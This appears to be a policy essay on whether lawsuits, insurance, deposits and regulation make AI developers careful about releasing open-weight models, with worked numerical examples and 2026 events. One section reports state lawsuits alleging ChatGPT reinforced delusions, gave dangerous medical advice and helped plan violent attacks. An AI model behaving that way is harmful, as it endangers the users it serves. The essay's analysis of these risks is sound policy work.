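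A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what models can do. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release, but it scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A developer can also widen the gap on purpose, as Moonshot did when it reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The general lag of 93 days may therefore understate how far K3.1 Pro trails on hacking.

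These estimates only partly support a developer who says that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They suggest a short wait, but the lag depends partly on developers' own decisions. Open models follow closely because Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and others keep publishing, and if they all stopped, the wait could be much longer. Each can argue that its own release does little damage because another will soon follow. AISI also cautions that past lags may not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

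### Whom does withholding delay?

An attacker doesn't have to wait for an open model. Commey lists other routes, such as stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries, and training a copy on a hosted model's answers. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service may find these easier than a small hospital would, so withholding a model could delay the hospital's defenders longer than it delays the attackers.

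In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate λ. If the published model is worth q to a group, publishing it at the start increases what that group can expect to have after t years by

q · e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table applies Commey's illustrative rates over one year and assumes the model is equally useful to everyone.

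| Group | Rate per year | Has a substitute after a year anyway | Share of the model's full usefulness that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 100% |

On these assumptions, withholding a model delays opportunists most, then defenders, then skilled attackers. That order can easily change. If skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 82 percent for the attackers and 22 percent for the defenders. A model can also be much more useful for attack than for defence. Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey warns that the lag between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs.

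If a hostile government already has an equivalent model, withholding yours doesn't disarm that government and may leave defenders without a tool they need. The remaining reasons to withhold are to stop less capable attackers and to avoid the permanent loss of control that comes with release. Those may still be good reasons, especially if many people would misuse a free model but wouldn't go to any trouble to get one.

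Developers can try to help defenders first by giving them early access. This works only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders do this and τ is the length of the early-access period, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the rate for skilled attackers. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need just under five months on average. Six months of early access then succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Eleven days, the interval between Kimi K3's announcement and the publication of its weights, would succeed about 7 percent of the time. With slow defenders and fast attackers, even unlimited time may not help much. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, the chance never exceeds 11 percent.

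The unilateralist's curse can also shorten this period. A company may promise defenders six months to make repairs, but the period ends as soon as any developer publishes an equivalent model.

### When acting alone is right

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hornbein argues against discouraging unilateral action because it has usually benefited the world. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Fear of punishment, loyalty and the wish to fit in already hold people back, he writes, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but would rather hear about specific harms than a vague warning against acting alone.

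Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their advice might not have made the past better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. In the 2013 paper, they call it embarrassing that their advice seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked out well in the past. We may remember the successes better than the failures. People may have deferred too much to authority, and the curse partly corrected that error. Or humanity may have been lucky, since many separate gambles on new ideas could have paid off together if they were in effect one large bet on science. The advice to hold back is still sound if the explanation is luck, but following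 it could make things worse if the explanation is excessive deference and people still defer too much.

A reader of Hornbein's post pointed out that some of the famous cases don't fit the model well. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, but the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had their own conduct to hide. This also supports Hornbein's side, because if most AI companies keep their weights private to protect revenue, the one that publishes may be correcting their bias. But companies that publish also have commercial reasons, and they can expect gratitude and new users, whereas Galileo expected punishment. Hornbein's demand that specific harms be identified is reasonable, and tests like AISI's can now meet it for hacking.

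Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2016 racing model, accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but thinks society often handles the problem without anyone having to be especially wise (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016). In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He also thinks entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless.

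He thinks the curse is most serious for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says that future AI combines all three. In the drug example, a doubtful molecule goes through years of trials before patients can buy it, but a model with open weights is available to everyone as soon as it is published, and no later check can stop it. A developer can add such checks only before publication, for example by letting outside testers examine the model.

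Giving too many people a veto creates the reverse problem, because they can block good releases. If five developers or governments must all approve a release worth +1, the most pessimistic one decides, and the release fails 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. Hugging Face's investigators benefited from the absence of such a veto because they needed only one developer to have published a capable model.

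## Does fear of lawsuits make developers carry the cost?

Only the company that loses a lawsuit has to pay the judgment, whereas a catastrophe would harm its competitors too. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore slow a race between developers when the fear of catastrophe can't, and it could restrain the most optimistic developer. Its effect depends on how much the company can pay and whether its victims can win in court.

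Suppose a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of causing injuries worth $100 million, and extra testing that costs $2 million would halve that chance. If the company has to compensate victims, the testing saves it $5 million in expected damages, so it pays for the testing out of self-interest. According to an article in Lawfare, the prospect of a costly settlement can have the same effect as a verdict. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it even more than the money it loses in court.

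### More damage than a company can pay

A company that would go bankrupt paying for a $100 billion disaster loses nothing more if the disaster costs $1 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that such a company spends too little on precautions and takes on too much dangerous work. It also has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims.

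An open-weight release with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $5 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

| | Company worth $1.75 trillion | Company worth $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most the owners can expect to lose | $1.75 billion | $50 million |
| Share of the expected harm | 35% | 1% |
| Share if victims have an even chance of winning | 17.5% | 0.5% |
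| Share if victims have a one in five chance | 7% | 0.2% |

The larger company is about the size of Anthropic after its first day of trading in November 2026, when the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion. A company that size would not publish the weights for an extra $500 million if it were sure to lose in court. It would publish if victims had only a one in five chance of winning, because it would then expect to lose $350 million. The smaller company would publish in either case.

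Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this argument in 2026, also using the example of a $5 trillion cyberattack. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it paid such a claim. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes when precautions cost money today.

Baker thinks this understates the incentive. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, he puts the expected loss at $40 million for the company and $500 million for society. He counts only half of the company's $800 billion market value because a claim of that size would already bankrupt it. This is a reasonable guess at how much victims could collect, but the owners would lose the full $800 billion, so their expected loss is closer to $80 million.

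A company that bears only a small share of the cost of harm can still have reason to prevent much of it, if the first precautions are the most effective. In Baker's model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety in its own interest, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. His figures imply that the smaller sum achieves about four-fifths of the larger sum's reduction in harm. This is less reassuring about publishing weights, which is closer to a yes-or-no decision.

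### What a victim has to prove

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mainly on tort law, the largely court-made rules on compensation for injuries. Under negligence, its most general rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants stricter rules, explains in Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* that a developer is liable only if it omitted a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove when nobody has yet found a reliable precaution.

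Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates the difficulty. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company is negligent if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly decide that releasing a dangerous model was negligent. Judges also relax the rules on proving causation when those rules would defeat the claims of a whole group of deserving victims. They did this for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who often couldn't show which manufacturer's product had made them ill.

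Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would apply this rule to the most powerful AI systems. The institute compares developing these systems to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that the rule could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth.

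Strict liability also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, and Ramakrishnan argues that it can make the problem worse. He describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. Adding up the costs, in millions of dollars, gives these totals:

| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Society's total |
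|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because that costs the company least. Under negligence, it avoids liability if it takes reasonable care. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company chooses that one, because it would pay $50 million for the programme and owe no damages.

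Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which is best for society. On these figures, that incentive isn't strong enough. If only the comprehensive programme counted as reasonable care, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability. It would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, at an expected total cost of $60 million.

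Either rule can discourage a developer from looking for dangers, because its own test results may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm or that the developer knew of the risk. The results can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation as a punishment. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that liability alone is inadequate, since society depends heavily on developers to discover these dangers.

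### Harm done with a downloaded model

Someone who misuses an open-weight model is usually a stranger to its developer. American courts have generally refused to hold the seller of a dangerous item, such as a gun, strictly liable when a buyer misuses it. Negligence law can extend liability further. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Victims could argue that publishing a dangerous model is at least as careless as failing to lock up a pathogen. The developer could answer that a published model, unlike stolen anthrax, has many legitimate users.

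The wrongdoer may also have changed the model. In product liability cases, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after sale, unless the manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration. Developers know that a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, so they would find it hard to argue that they couldn't have foreseen this. They would have a better defence if someone had taught the model a dangerous skill it didn't already have.

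AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that several states, including California and New York, have considered proposals to make developers legally liable when others misuse or modify their models. The article argues that this would discourage the development of advanced open models. Ramakrishnan also worries about losing the benefits of open release, and prefers a negligence standard partly because it lets a court weigh those benefits against the harm.

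Victims also have to show which model the wrongdoer used. A host may have a record of the requests, but someone running a downloaded copy doesn't have to keep one. Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward the more dangerous kind of release. Suppose hosted access would cause $100 million in expected harm, and victims could trace 60 percent of it to the developer. Open release would cause $300 million, but victims could trace only 10 percent. The developer would expect to pay $60 million for hosted access and only $30 million for open release. Negligence law offsets part of this advantage, because a court may treat the riskier form of release as careless in itself.

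Product liability, a separate body of law on defective products, can make it easier for victims to win, but American courts haven't settled whether it covers AI models. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled at an early stage of a case that Character Technologies' chatbot was a product. Even if other courts agree, product liability applies only to commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably covers a company that publishes a model's weights to promote its other business, but almost certainly doesn't cover a developer with no commercial motive.

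Negligence law still applies to a developer that gives its model away. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares a special exemption for open models to the discredited rule that charities couldn't be sued for the harm they did. He argues that a developer should have to take ordinary care even if its free model greatly benefits the public.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software and AI as products and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is still liable if a defect in that software causes harm.

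An AI company that publishes weights to win customers may well be acting commercially, so it can't rely on the exemption. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to their property or personal data. A hospital or power company couldn't use it to recover its own losses from a cyberattack. Many of the leading open models also come from Chinese companies, and foreign victims who win in court may struggle to collect damages from them.

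### The suits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry. Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

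Ramakrishnan describes a private suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If the family is right, OpenAI's wish to beat a rival outweighed its fear of lawsuits in 2024. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions, so the suits at least give them a reason to take some precautions.

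Suits of this kind can be expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But that is less than 0.4 percent of $5 trillion, and Meta can afford it. In a chatbot case, a court can identify the victim, and the company may have a record of the conversation. But after a cyberattack on a water system, the victims might not know whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

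The legal basis of the states' suits is narrow too. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws mainly deal with how a company treats its customers. The accusation closest to large-scale misuse is the one in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The suits are therefore good evidence that a developer can face serious legal trouble over everyday harm to its users, but weak evidence about liability for catastrophic harm to strangers.

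Developers can also lobby to reduce their liability. *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths* (Currier, 2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass deaths or financial disasters. X-Risk Daily, a news digest, reports that OpenAI backed such a limit in Illinois, then switched its support to a stricter bill with annual outside audits. A company that seeks protection from lawsuits evidently takes them seriously, but if it gets that protection, it has less reason to fear them.

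### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. For example, if an AI agent broke into a power company's control system but caused only a brief outage, the developer would pay for both the outage and the risk of a national blackout.

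To make a developer carry the full expected cost, the punitive damages have to equal

p · D / q

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, D is the damage it would do, and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment. For the $5 trillion example, p · D is $5 billion. If q is 20 percent, the court has to award $25 billion. If q is 1 percent, the award has to be $500 billion, which would bankrupt the $50 billion company many times over. For that company, the scheme can work in full only if such near misses are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, they need to be only about three times as likely.

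Weil concedes that his plan would work badly if developers expected near misses to be rare. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He therefore wants courts to consider how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the larger risk. In an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, he adds that liability can't make a company pay for provoking its rivals into a more reckless race.

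In a comment on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that "random judges and juries" shouldn't decide such highly technical questions, and predicts that lawyers would stretch the definition of a catastrophe to cover ordinary activities. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the near miss did $100 million in damage, a $25 billion award would be 250 times the compensation.

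### Making developers insure

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* explains. An insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect their work and refuse to cover them. But insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when the insurer's supervision is likely to outweigh this effect.

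Trout reported that ordinary business insurance probably covered most small losses from AI at the end of 2025, even though few policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. This was starting to change as insurers wrote more exclusions for AI. Policies almost always excluded losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and capped the payment for any single claim. The economy was therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

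Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. By his figures, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion at the time. It has since gone public, which has made it much better able to pay.

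In the $5 trillion example, $20 billion of fairly priced insurance would raise the share of harm that a $50 billion company bears from 1 to 1.4 percent. For a $1 billion start-up, the share would rise from 0.02 to 0.42 percent. Trout likewise expects insurance to make little difference to whether the largest developers are judgment-proof. He hopes it would correct overconfidence among founders and pay for safety research that benefits every company but none wants to fund alone.

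Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, through a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers. Ideally the developers would own the insurer together, which would give each a reason to watch the others. They couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research. Insurers have little past data for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and in other industries some have charged too little to win customers. If they did the same with AI, the requirement would make dangerous projects look safer than they are.

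Under a proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman, described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the other leading developers would jointly pay whatever a bankrupt one couldn't, which would give them good reason to stop a reckless competitor. But the reckless company still couldn't lose more than it owns, and foreign developers outside the scheme would pay nothing.

### A deposit before deployment

Tan, whose model explains why a shared catastrophe may not deter a race, proposes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying. If the developer deploys its system without an independent safety certificate, it loses the deposit, even if nothing goes wrong. Only the company that deploys risks this loss, so the loss still gives it a reason not to go first.

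In the earlier example, where the chance of safety is 90 percent and each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, the companies race for any prize above 1.1. By Tan's formula, a deposit of 50 raises this threshold to 6.7. A deposit of 200, twice one company's loss in a catastrophe, raises it to 23.3, the level that is best for both companies together.

In the formula, however, a company loses its deposit only when its system proves unsafe, which happens 10 percent of the time. If a company always loses its deposit for skipping the certificate, as Tan describes, a deposit of 20 has the same effect as a deposit of 200 that is lost 10 percent of the time. A regulator could therefore require a much smaller deposit, if the certificate is a reliable test of safety and developers can't avoid the rule.

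Tan accepts that no company could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the deposit would work best against disasters that people survive. Even then, a developer that expected to dominate the world might accept losing the deposit. Tan would therefore combine it with a rule requiring the winner to share the prize.

Nobody could collect damages after extinction, because there would be no victims to sue, no courts and no company to pay. Liability can affect that risk only if developers pay, or face a credible threat of having to pay, while everyone is still alive. In a footnote, Trout mentions his separate proposal that governments charge developers premiums for disasters too large for private insurers. For a 0.1 percent chance of $5 trillion in damage, the premium would be $5 billion. For a risk of extinction, the premium would effectively be a tax, since nobody could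 make a claim.

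## Does fear of regulation make developers careful?

A regulator can penalise a developer before anybody has been hurt. A company might be careful because it fears penalties for breaking existing rules, or stricter rules after an accident. The penalties fall on the company that breaks the rules, while stricter rules would usually bind the whole industry, including companies that had been careful.

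### What the existing rules can cost

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management was still voluntary. Three laws now require some of it from the developers of the most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
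| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar to California's, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
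| Open-weight models | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" | No exemption | No exemption |

Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion. The largest European fine would then be about $390 million, or 11 days of revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 40 minutes of revenue. The state could fine a company for several violations, but it would need hundreds to reach the European figure.

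Even the maximum European fine is too small to deter every harmful release. The company in the earlier example that could earn an extra $500 million by publishing its weights would still be $110 million better off after paying a $390 million fine. But it would also have to fear the European Commission's other powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model and require the company to reduce the model's risks.

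The European Commission doesn't seem eager to impose fines. It describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". A company can offer commitments during these talks, and, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. This may be a sensible way to improve safety, but it means a company can often expect to lose much less than 3 percent of its revenue.

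The two state laws mostly punish secrecy and broken promises. In California, a developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it can be fined, which gives some force to what used to be a voluntary document. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can reduce its risk of fines by promising less. A developer that follows a weak framework, reports honestly and still releases a dangerous model may owe no penalty under SB 53.

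All three laws can cover open-weight models. In Europe, the full duties apply to the most powerful ones, including foreign models offered there. In California and New York, the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller developer can publish a powerful model under much lighter rules.

### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

The United States has no comparable federal law, but in 2026 its government gained considerable influence over releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the government still hadn't published the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who could see them early.

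Conner had made his case at greater length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He traces the system to April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly ruled out using the arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

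Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. According to GovCon Wire, these included more access for government testers before release and fast warnings about ways around the safeguards.

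Losing a leading model for 18 days can cost a developer as much as a large fine, and the Commerce Department imposed such a loss on Anthropic in one evening, without a trial. If the two models had earned 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and no customers had switched to its other models, the loss would have been about 3 percent of annual revenue, the same as the maximum European fine.

Fear of punishment by regulators gives a company reason to be careful only to the extent that care makes punishment less likely. Suppose an order to withdraw a model would cost a company $1 billion. If careful testing cuts the chance of such an order from 20 to 5 percent, the testing is worth $150 million to the company. If the chance falls only to 18 percent, because officials often act on poor evidence or for political reasons, the same testing is worth $20 million.

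The June order looks closer to the second case, at least on Anthropic's account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the American and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. It believed the order rested on a narrow trick that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but points out that the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. A company watching these events might decide to test its models more thoroughly or to stay on better terms with the White House.

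Another company, OpenAI, responded quickly in its next release. On 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026).

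Conner infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI also wanted the government's help setting up a repeatable process for later models. Either way, Altman's statement is unusually direct evidence of what the company would have done without the request. OpenAI had chosen some safeguards itself, but it delayed for two weeks because the government asked it to.

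### Why this couldn't happen to published weights

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department because it hosted Fable on servers it controlled. If it had published the weights in May, the same order in June would have achieved very little, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. OpenAI's limited preview also depended on hosting.

A government therefore has to deter publication in advance or control something else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points. The specialised chips needed to run the largest models are an obvious place to apply them. The American government may have little room to act even before publication. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left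 it only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework covers only closed models and expressly places no restriction on open ones after their release. In principle, a developer could avoid the 30-day review by publishing its model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose too much subscription revenue to do that, but a company that makes its money in other ways might find the exemption attractive. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

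An extension would still have trouble reaching Chinese developers. The American framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to want that. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for banning open models that fail a safety review, but quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans from using them. Peng is probably right about models that are already public, but a ban could still stop an American company from publishing a new one. That would matter if no foreign developer was about to release something similar.

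As a side effect, the withdrawal gave people a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off, because it showed that the government could shut down a hosted model overnight. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among customers outside the United States. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

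### When somebody else has the accident

Fear of stricter rules gives a developer less reason to be careful when other companies' accidents could also bring them. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 2 percent chance this year of an accident that would lead to rules costing every developer $10 billion. Extra precautions would halve one developer's chance of causing such an accident and cost it $200 million. They would reduce that developer's expected losses by only about $100 million, so it would have no financial reason to take them, even though they would reduce the five developers' combined expected losses by about $500 million.

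| Who takes the precautions | Chance of new rules | Expected cost of the rules to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | $961 million |
| One developer | 8.7% | $869 million |
| All five | 4.9% | $490 million |

A developer that takes precautions alone spends $200 million to save $92 million. If all five developers take them, each still spends $200 million but saves $471 million. All five would be better off, but fear of regulation doesn't give any of them enough reason to start. A developer that takes precautions alone also gets little protection, because most of the remaining risk comes from the other four.

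The calculation assumes that new rules hurt all developers equally. A company that already takes the required precautions would lose less from the rules than its competitors, and might even gain from them. That gives companies more reason to take precautions before rules require them, but a company that has done so has less reason to fear an accident at another company.

One developer's actions can bring regulation on the whole industry, and events in 2026 partly fit this pattern. Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, rather than an accident, led to an order covering the whole American industry, and OpenAI had to limit a launch soon afterwards. The export controls, however, applied only to Anthropic. A careful company would be much safer from regulation if governments could reliably single out the careless one, but misuse of a downloaded model is hard to trace.

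### Lobbying for rules and against them

Companies that fear regulation can also spend money to prevent it. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill with much heavier duties than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor negotiated a version with no ban and a maximum fine of $3 million.

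The federal order had a similar history. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The signed version gives it 30 days. Tech Jacks Solutions cites press reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he shelved the draft, but the White House hasn't confirmed those reports.

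Some developers have asked for binding rules too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. On the day it had to withdraw its models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York laws, and a similar one from Illinois, into federal law and then barring states from adding their own rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

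Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, cautions against assuming that such calls are purely public-spirited. Companies may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up with rivals. On this reading, a company can sincerely want to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, much like the five developers in the table.

A less flattering explanation is that large companies want rules they can easily afford. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller and open-source developers worry about rules that favour "government-approved" closed models. OpenAI's proposal fits both explanations. It would bind competitors nationwide, but it would also stop states from going further than laws whose largest fines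 equal a few hours of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic's request is harder to explain as wanting cheap rules, because a power to block releases could cost it far more than a fine.

### Is a threat enough?

If a company keeps a dangerous model on its servers only because it expects the government to punish publication, its caution doesn't show that the government could safely leave the decision to the company. Fear of regulation is therefore a poor argument for self-regulation, though defenders of self-regulation sometimes count it among a developer's own reasons for caution. An observer who sees careful companies and few penalties may conclude that the government doesn't need the power to punish them. If the government then gives up that power, the companies may stop being careful.

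Defenders reasonably reply that a credible threat of regulation may be enough, without officials writing detailed rules or approving each model. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. Detailed rules also take years to write, and an agency with few experts could easily write bad ones. If the threat works, the government rarely has to carry it out, and companies, which understand their own models best, can decide how to avoid the harm.

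This is a good argument against detailed control, but it is incompatible with the claim that developers can decide alone. By the standard used so far, developers' incentives are adequate when an outside authority would add little. Here the authority adds the threat of regulation, and somebody has to keep that threat credible.

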